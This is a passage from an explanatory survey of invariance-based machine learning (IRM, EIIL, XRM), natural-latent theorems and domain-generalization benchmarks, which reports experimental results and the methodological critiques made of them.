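MCOLOR is a worse case for EIIL because color is now the stable feature. The reference model relies on color, so EIIL learns to avoid it. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, EIIL's test accuracy on MCOLOR was 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training.

EIIL's second step has a further weakness. Creager and colleagues show that putting every example labeled 1 in one environment and all other examples in the other violates the invariance condition as badly as any split can. Because this splits the examples by the target itself, no useful feature could be invariant across it. EIIL's good results therefore depend on the search settling on a more helpful split.

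### Training twins on each other's mistakes

Ordinary networks also memorize exceptions, which hides the mistakes that EIIL needs. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better environments from reference models that they hadn't fully trained. But knowing when to stop usually requires some examples with known environments. XRM, the method that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, avoids this:

1. Divide the training examples at random between two networks, called twins.
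2. Have each twin predict the labels of the examples it isn't training on. If it confidently disagrees with a label, replace the label with its prediction for the rest of training. The chance of replacement rises with confidence. With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time.
3. Keep training on the changed labels, so that both twins come to rely more and more on whatever they found easiest to learn.
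4. Put an example in one environment if either twin gets its original label wrong, and in the other if both get it right.

Pezeshki and colleagues then used these environments with GroupDRO, which trains a model to do as well as possible on the group where it is least accurate. Averaged over seven datasets, accuracy on that worst group was 78.1% with XRM's environments, 70.1% with environments labeled by people, and 61.6% when the classes were the only groups.

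XRM's entire lead over human environment labels comes from Colored MNIST, where it scores 69.7% against 10.1%. On the other six datasets, XRM averages 79.5% and human labels average 80.1%, an impressive result for a method that uses none. Human labels score only 10.1% on Colored MNIST because color predicts the class correctly at least 80% of the time in both original environments. A method that optimizes for the worst group will therefore rely on color rather than the digit. XRM instead puts the images with misleading colors in a separate group.

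To find out when XRM fails, Pezeshki and colleagues trained on four versions of the dataset. The versions come in pairs whose pooled training data are indistinguishable:

| Pooled data | Stable feature | Ordinary training | XRM with GroupDRO | Using only the stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 75%, color 85% | Digit | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Digit 75%, color 85% | Color | 85% | 57% | 85% |
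| Digit 85%, color 75% | Digit | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Digit 85%, color 75% | Color | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM does well when the digit is the stable feature and badly when the color is, regardless of which predicts the label better. It treats the feature a network learns most easily as spurious, which is often a good guess for photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no labeled environments, XRM separated planes in blue skies and deer on green land from less typical pictures of planes and deer.

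But sometimes people mean the easy feature. A network that sorts pictures of traffic lights into "stop" and "go" will presumably learn red and green first, and it should. If XRM treated color as a shortcut, the next model might learn to use the lamp's position instead.

Matymov and colleagues instead let the system choose its environments from a range of transformations. On Colored MNIST, their version of IRM reached 72.3% test accuracy, against 66.8% with the usual environments. But the researchers still supplied the range. For Colored MNIST, the transformations varied how reliably the color predicts the label. If they had varied how reliably the digit predicts it, the same method would presumably have learned the color.

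For another dataset, the range consisted of rotations, and the method raised the worst accuracy from 65.8% to 94.2%. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, which is harmless in this task because both digits have the same label. If the task were to name the digit, somebody would have to notice the problem and remove that rotation from the range.

### Whether environments carry human judgement

These cases suggest that a search for invariance finds a concept that somebody has already built into the choice of environments. In Colored MNIST, IRM rejects color because the designers chose to vary its correlation with the label across environments. Nozick's admissible transformations raised the same problem.

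If environments get their value from human judgement, then two teams that disagree about the purpose of a task should extract different features from the same data, and environments chosen by someone who didn't know the purpose should seldom pick out the concept people mean.

However, people don't always choose environments with an answer in mind. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares environments to natural experiments, with one environment as the control group and the others as treatment groups. Hospitals, for example, are founded for reasons unrelated to testing X-ray classifiers. If a feature predicts disease equally well at two of them, researchers have discovered something about the world.

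On this view, data splits that arose for unrelated reasons, such as by hospital, year or make of scanner, should tend to favor the same features. They should also sometimes surprise the people who collected the data. For example, comparing hospitals might reveal that a model relies on chest tubes, even if none of its designers had thought of them.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the house price experiment, using dates that existed for other reasons improved predictions. In the satellite experiment, location and climate were both natural sources of information, but one worked better than the other, and explaining why required causal reasoning. When a few sources leave the answer open, adding more can help, as the third shed did for the gardener. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes simulations in which a third environment has the same effect.

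Natural sources still involve some choice, since someone decides to compare hospitals rather than wards or radiologists. A researcher could also try many groupings until one gave an answer they liked. Peters and colleagues allow several groupings if the statistical test is made stricter to compensate. The stricter test guards against chance results, but it can't reveal a difference that none of the groupings captured.

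The more serious problem is that a natural split can favor a feature that people don't mean. For example, two offices might mark each file's category with a handwritten digit and a colored sticker. Clerks in both offices choose the right sticker 85% of the time. The digits are right 80% of the time in one office and 70% in the other, where the clerks write more carelessly. This natural split of the pool varies the digit's accuracy but not the sticker's, so invariance favors the sticker.

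A search for invariance would correctly identify the sticker as the stable guide to a file's category. That would satisfy someone who wanted the files sorted, but someone who wanted a machine that reads handwriting would say the system had learned the wrong thing. Comparing more offices with the same habits wouldn't change the result.

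## Theorems on when two learners must have the same concept

In the offices with stickers and digits, each file's category was given, and searching for stability meant finding a reliable way to predict it. People also form concepts without being given a target, and sometimes they form the same ones. Several theorems describe conditions under which two learners must form the same concepts. These theorems concern hidden (latent) variables, which a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe, as a coin's bias explains a long run of heads.

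*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) gives an example. Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob models the same numbers with a complicated neural network. They offer the same odds on every bet. Alice's model contains a quantity she calls the bias, but it isn't obvious that anything in Bob's model corresponds to it.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. They suppose that the data come in two parts, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and that Alice and Bob agree on this division and on the probability of everything they might observe. The answer depends on two conditions:

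- **Mediation:** once we know the hidden variable, X<sub>1</sub> tells us nothing more about X<sub>2</sub>.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the hidden variable from X<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. A measurement in any small region gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region tell us almost nothing about those in a distant one. The color of a bicycle is redundant, since most patches of the frame show it, but it doesn't mediate, because even when we know that a bicycle is red, dropped handlebars make a narrow saddle more likely.

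### The translation theorem

The central step is a proof that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Suppose Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant. Alice can calculate hers from X<sub>1</sub> or from X<sub>2</sub>, and the two results always agree. Given the value of Bob's variable, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent, so Alice's two results are too. But independent quantities can't always agree unless neither varies, so Alice's variable has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

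Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Instead of a summary, Bob might use X<sub>1</sub> itself as his hidden variable. X<sub>1</sub> mediates because once we know it, X<sub>2</sub> can't give us any more information about it. He could equally use X<sub>2</sub>. So if Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's whenever his mediates, hers must be a function of X<sub>1</sub> alone and also of X<sub>2</sub> alone, which is what redundancy requires. The theorem assumes that Alice's variable mediates too. Otherwise she could get the guarantee with a constant, which is a function of every variable.

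If both of them use natural latents, each variable is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information.

The theorem also tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss). The uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once we know Bob's is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The mediation error is the information the two parts still share once we know Bob's variable. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that can remain after we see only one part.

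In their worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. Beforehand, she considers every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. Whether heads or tails won the first batch is nearly redundant, because the same side usually wins the second. After seeing the second batch, Carol would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first batch.

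### What two batches of flips share

The winning side is a poor summary of the coin, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time will both give "heads". We can calculate how well the winning side and other candidates meet the two conditions. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information in total.

| Hidden variable | Shared information left unexplained | Information about it missing from one batch |
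|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Share of heads in the first batch, in bands of 10 points | 1.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Winning side in the first batch | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| First flip | 3.6 bits | 0.7 bits |

The last column lists how much the other batch would add to what one batch already shows. The first flip explains almost none of what the batches share, and the second batch is little help in guessing it. The bias does much better on both counts, though not perfectly.

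The half bit is still missing when the batches are longer. As *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains, a second batch doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however much data there was. But longer batches share more information, about 8.9 bits with a million flips in each, so the half bit matters less. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* treats the bias "to reasonable precision" as the natural latent. Rounding makes the variable easier to recover from one batch, but it leaves some of the agreement between batches unexplained, as the second row of the table shows.

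This trade-off is general. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* proves that for any hidden variable and any two parts of the data,

missing from part 1 + missing from part 2 = information the parts together carry about the variable − information they share + shared information left unexplained

Together, the two batches carry about 4.9 bits of information about the exact bias, so the right-hand side is 4.9 − 3.9 + 0 = 1 bit, or half a bit per batch.

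A little noise can also destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob see the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If a fresh coin toss replaces Bob's bit 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer anything that both can determine with certainty from what they see. The theorem is therefore useful for noisy data only if approximate natural latents are good enough.

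*Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if any hidden variable approximately meets the conditions, even one with random noise of its own, then some fixed function of the data does too, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors soon cut the factor to 96, but this is still too large to be useful for the coin. The exact bias has a total error of 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a function with a total error of at most 96 bits, while a variable that never changes has a total error of only 3.9 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the result much more useful.

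### How redundancy differs from invariance

Redundancy, like invariance, requires different pieces of evidence to lead to the same answer. But invariance concerns how a feature relates to a label across several environments, whereas redundancy concerns the parts of a single example. Redundancy therefore requires no label or set of environments, though someone still has to decide how to divide the data into parts.

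*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) connects the two ideas. It considers data mixed from several sources, with one fixed rule for reading a hidden variable off the data. If the variable is approximately natural in the mixture, and small changes to the proportions don't affect how well it meets the conditions, then it is also approximately natural in each source. The guarantee is weaker for rare sources. The error for a source that makes up 1% of the mixture could be 100 times the error for the whole mixture. The question behind the theorem was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing.

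This is a form of stability under reweighting, but it applies to the relations between parts of the data, so it can favor features that IRM would reject. Suppose we cut each Colored MNIST image into top and bottom halves. Any half with ink in it shows the color, so the color is redundant, but it isn't invariant because its relation to the label changes between environments. The digit group has a stable relation to the label, so it is invariant. It isn't redundant, though, because the bottom half of a 7 can look just like the bottom half of a 1, which belongs to a different group.

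That isn't a fault in either condition, because people share the concept of red whatever it predicts. But it means redundancy can't replace the label when someone wants a system to learn one particular concept. In photographs of cows, the left and right halves often both show enough of the animal to identify it, but both also show grass. If Bob's hidden variables explain everything the halves have in common, they must contain the information that there is a cow and that there is grass. The theorem doesn't determine whether Bob represents them separately, or which of them he would call "cow".

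### Recovering hidden causes from several environments

Causal representation learning uses several environments and needs no labels. It assumes that a few hidden causal variables generate data such as pixels, and its theorems give conditions under which the data are enough to identify those variables. If they are, any two learners that fit the data and satisfy the assumptions must have found the same variables, apart from differences that the data can't rule out.

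The usual goal is to recover the variables up to permutation and rescaling, which *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) defines for linear models. Two learners that achieve this may list their variables in different orders and measure them in different units, such as feet and meters, but neither can have a variable that blends two of the other's.

Such results need strong assumptions about how the environments differ. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable are enough. An intervention is perfect if it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. For example, a powerful heater and cooler might make a shed's temperature independent of the weather. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023)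 proves a similar result without requiring the learner to know which pairs of environments disturb the same variable. With ten hidden variables, that still takes twenty environments with interventions.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, object that interventions on single variables are unrealistic when nobody knows the variables in advance, so they allow the environments to differ in more general ways. For linear causal models, they can still recover the whole network of causes and effects, but some variables may remain mixed with others.

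Spirtes's two particles show why the assumption matters. If each environment disturbs one particle and leaves the other alone, a theorem of this kind implies that a learner will recover the two positions. If each environment disturbs one of C and D, the two blends of the positions, and leaves the other unchanged, the same theorem implies that the learner will recover C and D instead. Two learners with the same data would agree in either case, but which variables they agreed on would depend on how someone had made the environments.

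The natural latents theorem assumes less about the learners, since Bob can use any hidden variable that mediates and the theorem requires no interventions. But it assumes more about the data, because it helps only where a natural latent exists.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's work on natural latents grew out of a broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction* states that most systems have a much simpler summary that contains whatever matters far away, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions consist of redundant information. The translation theorem supports a link between the two claims, since redundant information is what carries over from one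 learner to another. But it doesn't show that learners will pick out that information and use it.

Chan and colleagues also object that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to its right. We can work out which side they are on from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. Physicists also describe two particles by their center of mass and the distance between them. In that description, we can work out the side only from the center of mass, so the information is no longer redundant.

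A defender can reply that the physical world has a preferred division into parts. Things mostly affect their neighbors, and our senses take in one region at a time, so no ordinary observer would start with variables that blend distant places. This is a reasonable answer for gases and cows, although the center of mass of a large group of particles is a sensible variable that blends distant places. It is less clear what the neighboring parts would be for a concept like inflation. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the division.

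A second learner can also hold the same information in an unusable form. If Bob's variable is an encrypted version of Alice's, hers is a function of his, but it may be impossible to compute in practice. Or Alice might track a gear's speed and its temperature while Bob tracks two blends of them. Each can translate the other's variables exactly, but most people would hesitate to call their concepts the same. Goodman's "green" and "grue" raise the same difficulty. If Alice and Bob agree on all predictions, they expect the same emeralds in 2031, but one can still describe them using "green" and the other using "grue". This seems to me the most serious gap between translation and a shared concept, because the theorem is designed not to depend on how a learner arranges its information.

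Some of the objections from 2023 are now weaker. Chan and colleagues objected that the theorems of the time described what happens in an infinite limit, whereas useful abstractions apply at ordinary distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem applies to any two parts of the data, at any distance, and gives explicit bounds on the error.

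Those bounds don't cover disagreement about predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in 2<sup>50</sup>. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits out of a million, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty. This may be more a problem with the measure than with the concepts, since Alice and Bob would make very different bets about the output. But a person and a machine will never agree exactly, so applying the theorems to them requires a better definition of when predictions are close.

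There is also no general theorem yet that learners converge on natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal argument. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts share, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to keep it. It also contains everything that can be recovered from each part alone, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

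Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof of convergence for a much simpler case, networks built only from linear layers. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data by the usual method of small random steps, learn the same representation up to a rotation. Most of the equally good solutions don't have this property, so the training method must favor those that do. The proof also suggests at least six ways the convergence can break down. In addition, a rotation can blend variables, just as Bob blended speed and temperature. Experiments have to determine how far people and practical networks agree.

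Some human concepts fail the conditions when the data is divided in the obvious way. A person can tell a dandelion's species from either its leaf or its root, but can't tell from either whether the gardener wants it there, so "weed" is not redundant across the parts of the plant. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader made the related point that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. "Weed" might pass if the two parts of the data were separate conversations with the gardener, but only someone who already knew that weeds depend on what gardeners want would think to divide the data that way.

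## Results on datasets built to have a known answer

It would be hard to check whether a trained network had learned a concept like "weed", because nobody has a formula for what counts as one. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they decide which feature has a stable relation to the label. The best known is Colored MNIST, where the digit has a stable relation to the label but the color doesn't. Most results on it date from 2019 to 2023 and come from networks that are tiny by current standards, so they are evidence about the training method rather than about what today's systems can do.

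### The 2019 experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network ten times with each method and averaged the results:

| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (in its practical version, IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |
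| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

No rule based on the digit and the color can exceed 85% accuracy on the pooled training data. The ordinary network reached 87.4%, so it must also have memorized some of the images whose labels the designers had flipped.

IRM closed about 50 points of the 56-point accuracy gap between ordinary training and the network that saw only gray images. It probably still used color a little, since its accuracy fell by 3.9 points from training to test, compared with 0.5 for the gray network. Arjovsky and colleagues also checked how often the label was 1 at each level of the IRM network's output. The rates were roughly the same in all three environments, except where the network was most confident. The researchers suspected that they had too few examples at those extremes to estimate the small differences between environments.

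They add that a method that makes the outputs for each label look alike in every environment could in principle have solved this task equally well, because the labels and the digits are equally common in all three environments. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore not specific to IRM's definition of invariance.

### Tuning with the answer in view

IRMv1 requires choosing how heavily to penalize instability and when to start. According to *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a rival method, the settings for the 2019 result came from a random search over 50 trials. The winning trial used a penalty weight of 1 for the first 190 of its 501 training steps, which is close to ordinary training, and then raised it to about 91,257.

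Kamath and colleagues explain that the search selected the network with the highest minimum accuracy across environments, including the test environment. Nobody tuned ordinary training this way.

This makes the comparison unfair. A more serious problem for anyone interested in concepts is that keeping whichever of 50 networks does best after the colors reverse uses a third environment, which is far more informative than the two training environments. The method is supposed to detect from those two alone that color is unreliable. Choosing by training accuracy wouldn't have worked, because a network that relies on color scores about 87% in training and a good one about 71%.

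Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 random settings drawn from the same ranges, using squared error. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ordinary training, so the penalty itself does help. But the run that scored best on the training environments did notably worse at test than a rule that made the same neutral prediction for every image.

### Repeating the experiment

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent replication posted on GitHub, ran into the same difficulty. After trying many settings, its author got accuracy above 70% in training and 60% at test, but the results depended on the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave every image the same output, which satisfies the invariance condition, and accuracy stuck at 50%. When it was too light, the network learned the color and scored about 10% at test. The author stopped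 training when accuracy looked acceptable in every environment, including the test environment, and admitted that this was bad practice but could find no principled alternative. A separate environment for choosing the settings would help, but would bring the number of environments needed to at least four.

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022), co-written by two of IRM's inventors, tested nine methods of this general type, each with five penalty weights. All nine failed when training began from random weights, even though the researchers used the test results to pick the best settings. Ordinary training beforehand helped, but too much of it could lower test performance by more than 20 points. Chen and colleagues likewise found that IRMv1 needed exhaustive tuning of both the penalty and the length of the ordinary training.

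Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou then started six of the methods from the correct solution, a network trained on images without the misleading color. Even with the heaviest penalty they had tried, training still made the network rely on color. They suggest that the penalties may accept wrong solutions, or may be too weak to keep the network at the correct one. The second explanation seems likelier for IRMv1, because the wrong solutions that Kamath and colleagues found appear only when the digit predicts the label much more reliably than it does here.

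Learning the features first and choosing among them afterwards helped most. Zhang and colleagues trained one network, sorted the examples by whether it got them right, and trained a second network to do well on both groups. They combined the features from both networks into a single representation and froze it. IRMv1 was then used only to select among these features, and its test accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 54.0% from random weights. Ordinary training on the same frozen features reached 35.6%. So the penalty seems able to select the stable feature, but it is poor at getting a network to learn one.

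Colored MNIST is also a favorable case for IRM. Both labels are equally common in each training environment, so red and green images are too, and color doesn't indicate which environment an image came from. If it did, a network could satisfy IRM's condition by handling each environment separately, with no shared features to compare. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) introduces a variant, CMNIST+, in which color is more closely tied to the environment. As the training data shifted in steps from Colored MNIST towards CMNIST+, IRM's accuracy gradually fell on both test sets.

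Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, compared seven versions of IRM on seven datasets and found three faults in common practice:

- Researchers had overlooked the effect of batch size, which is the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment. The 2019 experiment used 25,000 at a time, half of the training data. Small batches did better than a range of techniques designed for large ones.
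- A poorly chosen test environment can give a false impression of invariance. For example, if color matched the label 75% of the time at test, a network that used only color would score the same as one that used only the digit. The remedy is to test in many different environments.
- One version of IRM produces a group of separate predictors when the aim was a single rule for all environments. The researchers proposed a variant that requires the predictors to agree.

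Better methods now come close to solving the original task. The version of IRM that Matymov and colleagues published in 2025 reached 72.3% accuracy, almost matching the 2019 network that was given only gray images. However, the 2025 version chose its own environments from a range the researchers supplied.

### Six small linear problems

Images add difficulties of their own, so a simpler test is whether these methods work when a linear rule is enough. Arjovsky and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on linear problems, IRM usually estimated the correct weights far more accurately than ordinary training did. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) introduced a harder set of tests in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. Three of the five authors had also worked on the IRM paper.

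Each problem has five stable features, five unstable ones and three environments with 10,000 examples each:

1. In the first problem, the system predicts a number from its causes and its effects, as in the gardener's shed.
2. The second imitates cows and camels. The animal's features determine the label completely, but they are a hundred times fainter than the background's. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the three environments.
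3. In the third, the stable features separate two classes by a narrow gap. The unstable features separate them by a wide gap, but in a different direction in each environment.

The other three problems repeat these with the features mixed together, so that no single input is stable. At test time, the researchers shuffle the unstable features among the examples, so those features no longer help with prediction.

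They compared ordinary training, IRMv1, IGA and ANDMask. IGA penalizes a model when the same adjustment would change its error differently in different environments. ANDMask adjusts the model only in directions that reduce the error in most environments. For reference, they also trained a model on data in which the unstable features were already shuffled. The table gives the average error over the three environments, as a squared error for the first problem and as the share of wrong answers for the others.

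| Problem | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | IGA | ANDMask | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| The same, blended | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| The same, blended | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Narrow gap | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| The same, blended | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

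IRMv1 and ANDMask come close to the reference on both versions of the first problem, and no method comes close on the other four. The cows and camels result is especially awkward for IRM, because that example motivated it. IRMv1 misclassified 43%, 50% and 42% of the test examples in the three environments. A rule that used only the background would have the same error rates once the backgrounds were shuffled, so IRMv1 appears to have learned only the background.

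The tuning may be part of the explanation. Aubin and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on held-out examples from the training environments, where the background is still useful. This avoids using the known answer to tune the methods, but it can favor settings that let the model use the background.

The number of environments also matters. On the third problem, IRMv1 approached the ideal result with about six environments, one more than the number of unstable features. This agrees with the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues proved for a similar model. On cows and camels, ordinary training continued to outperform IRMv1 even with more environments.

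### Swapping the digit and the color

A method can do well on Colored MNIST without using stability. Networks learn color more easily than shape, so a method that avoids the easiest feature will end up using the digit. To distinguish such methods from those that use stability, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou changed the noise so that the digit was still stable but now also predicted the label better than color did in training. Test accuracy fell from 70.9% to 51.0% for a method that selects the second-easiest feature, and rose from 69.9% to 80.3% for IRMv1 using the frozen features.

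The cleanest test is MCOLOR, a dataset built by Lin and colleagues in which the color is stable and the digit is unstable. A method that follows stability should discard what people call the digit. IRM reached 84.7% test accuracy on MCOLOR, 0.3 points below a network that used only the color. IRM can't have been relying on the digit, because the digit was nearly always misleading at test. On Colored MNIST, the corresponding shortfall was 5.7 points.

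Someone who can read numbers has the same concept of a 7 in both datasets. The feature IRM selected changed with the environments, so its success on the original version can't come from a tendency toward selecting features that people would recognize. A person who knew that color helps to produce the label in MCOLOR would also sort those images by color, as IRM did. But that person would be using knowledge of how the data was produced, whereas IRM had only the split into environments.

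MCOLOR is an easy test in one respect, because ordinary training does well on it too. Ordinary training also did well when Pezeshki and colleagues made the stable color less predictive than the digit in training, though they didn't run IRM on that version. In both swapped versions, the stable feature is also easier to learn, so a network might find it without using the environments. The swap is informative mainly when compared with the original, where IRM has to overcome the network's tendency to rely on color.

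Kamath and colleagues also swapped the roles of color and the digit's shape, including at noise levels where their theory predicts IRMv1 will fail. The failure was clearest when color was stable and the network processed color and shape separately. In that case, the theory predicts IRMv1 will rely on shape more than ordinary training does. A flaw in the penalty can therefore lead a network to keep the feature people would name.

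In all these experiments, the designers decided which feature would be stable. The results can show whether a method finds that feature, but not how often the features people care about are the stable ones in ordinary data. Even if a method scored perfectly on Colored MNIST, we still wouldn't know whether the shape of cows varies less between countries than the way people photograph them.

In a more recent experiment, a feature can be unstable across environments and still be relevant to the label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a version of Colored MNIST with two settings. In the first, the label depends only on whether the digit is odd or even, and color is a distraction. In the second, color directly affects the label, but by an amount that varies across environments. A search for invariance would reject color in both settings. The paper's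 proposed method models the environments explicitly, so it can avoid overusing color in the first setting and still benefit from it in the second.

The second setting resembles judging whether apples are ripe. Green skin is a sign that a Red Delicious is unripe, but a ripe Granny Smith is also green. The relation between color and ripeness would therefore vary across orchards that grow different varieties, and a method that uses only stable relations would have to exclude color, which is one of the first things people look at.

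## Benchmarks on natural images and records

Researchers who work with natural images and records usually can't check whether a method kept the stable feature. They don't know which feature that is, because nobody set in advance how, for example, an apple's color relates to its ripeness. Instead, they test whether a model trained in several environments predicts well in a new one, a task called domain generalization. If the stable features are the ones people mean, methods designed to find them should do well on this task, since people in the new environment presumably use the labels in the same way. On most benchmarks, these methods have done little or no better than ordinary training, though the benchmarks themselves may be part of the reason.

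### DomainBed

By 2020 there were more than thirty methods for domain generalization, but researchers had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to want IRM to fail.

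Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets. One is Colored MNIST, and another rotates the MNIST digits by a different angle in each environment. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style of the picture. VLCS takes its photographs from four collections, and Terra Incognita takes its photographs from four of the wildlife camera locations that Beery and colleagues studied. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the others.

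The nine methods included ordinary training and IRM. Four of the others try to make the distribution of the features match across environments. Most of the methods have settings of their own, such as the weight of a penalty, and the 2019 results on Colored MNIST had depended on choosing these with the test environment in view. DomainBed tries 20 random settings for each method and chooses among them in three ways:

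- Set aside a fifth of the examples from each training environment, and keep the model that is most accurate on them.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, train on the rest, and keep the settings that do best on the environments left out.
- Keep the model that is most accurate on examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and say it isn't a valid way to compare methods, since nobody would have those examples in practice.

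They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) and IRM in unseen environments.

| Dataset | ERM, chosen on training environments | IRM, chosen on training environments | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
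| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by leaving out training environments, ordinary training averaged 63.8% and IRM averaged 62.9%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point, however they chose the settings. They extended the comparison to fourteen methods and 58,000 models for the published version of the paper (2021). The result was the same, and no improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant.

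IRM's small lead over ordinary training under oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it trails by 1.8 points on average, and about half of that shortfall comes from DomainNet. Even on Colored MNIST, IRM has no advantage unless someone chooses its settings using data from the test environment.

Ordinary training scored 52% on Colored MNIST in DomainBed, compared with 17% in the 2019 experiment. The DomainBed score is higher because it is an average over three splits of the dataset, and in two of them the training data includes the environment with reversed colors. In those two splits, color matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so a network gains little by using it. A model that scored about 73% on those two splits and 10% on the third would average 52%.

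Ordinary training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than earlier studies had, and partly because they used data augmentation, altering the training pictures at random. They cropped and flipped the photographs, shifted the colors and turned one picture in ten gray. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, because a model that sees the same cow in many colors can't rely much on its color. They didn't augment the MNIST datasets, because they knew the answer there and could too easily have picked the right alteration.

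So this version of ordinary training already contains a kind of invariance. Somebody had to judge that a gray cow is still a cow, which is much like deciding which of Nozick's transformations are admissible. DomainBed therefore tests whether stability across the given environments adds anything to the stability that researchers build in by hand, not whether invariance is useful in general. On these datasets it added almost nothing. A tie can also mean that tuning set a method's penalty close to zero, where many of the methods behave like ordinary training.

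The WILDS benchmark uses data closer to practical applications, such as tissue slides from different hospitals and online comments that mention different demographic groups. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that WILDS's creators tested IRM and a version of CORAL, one of the methods that match features across environments, and that neither improved on ordinary training on any of the datasets.

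### Pretraining and more recent benchmarks

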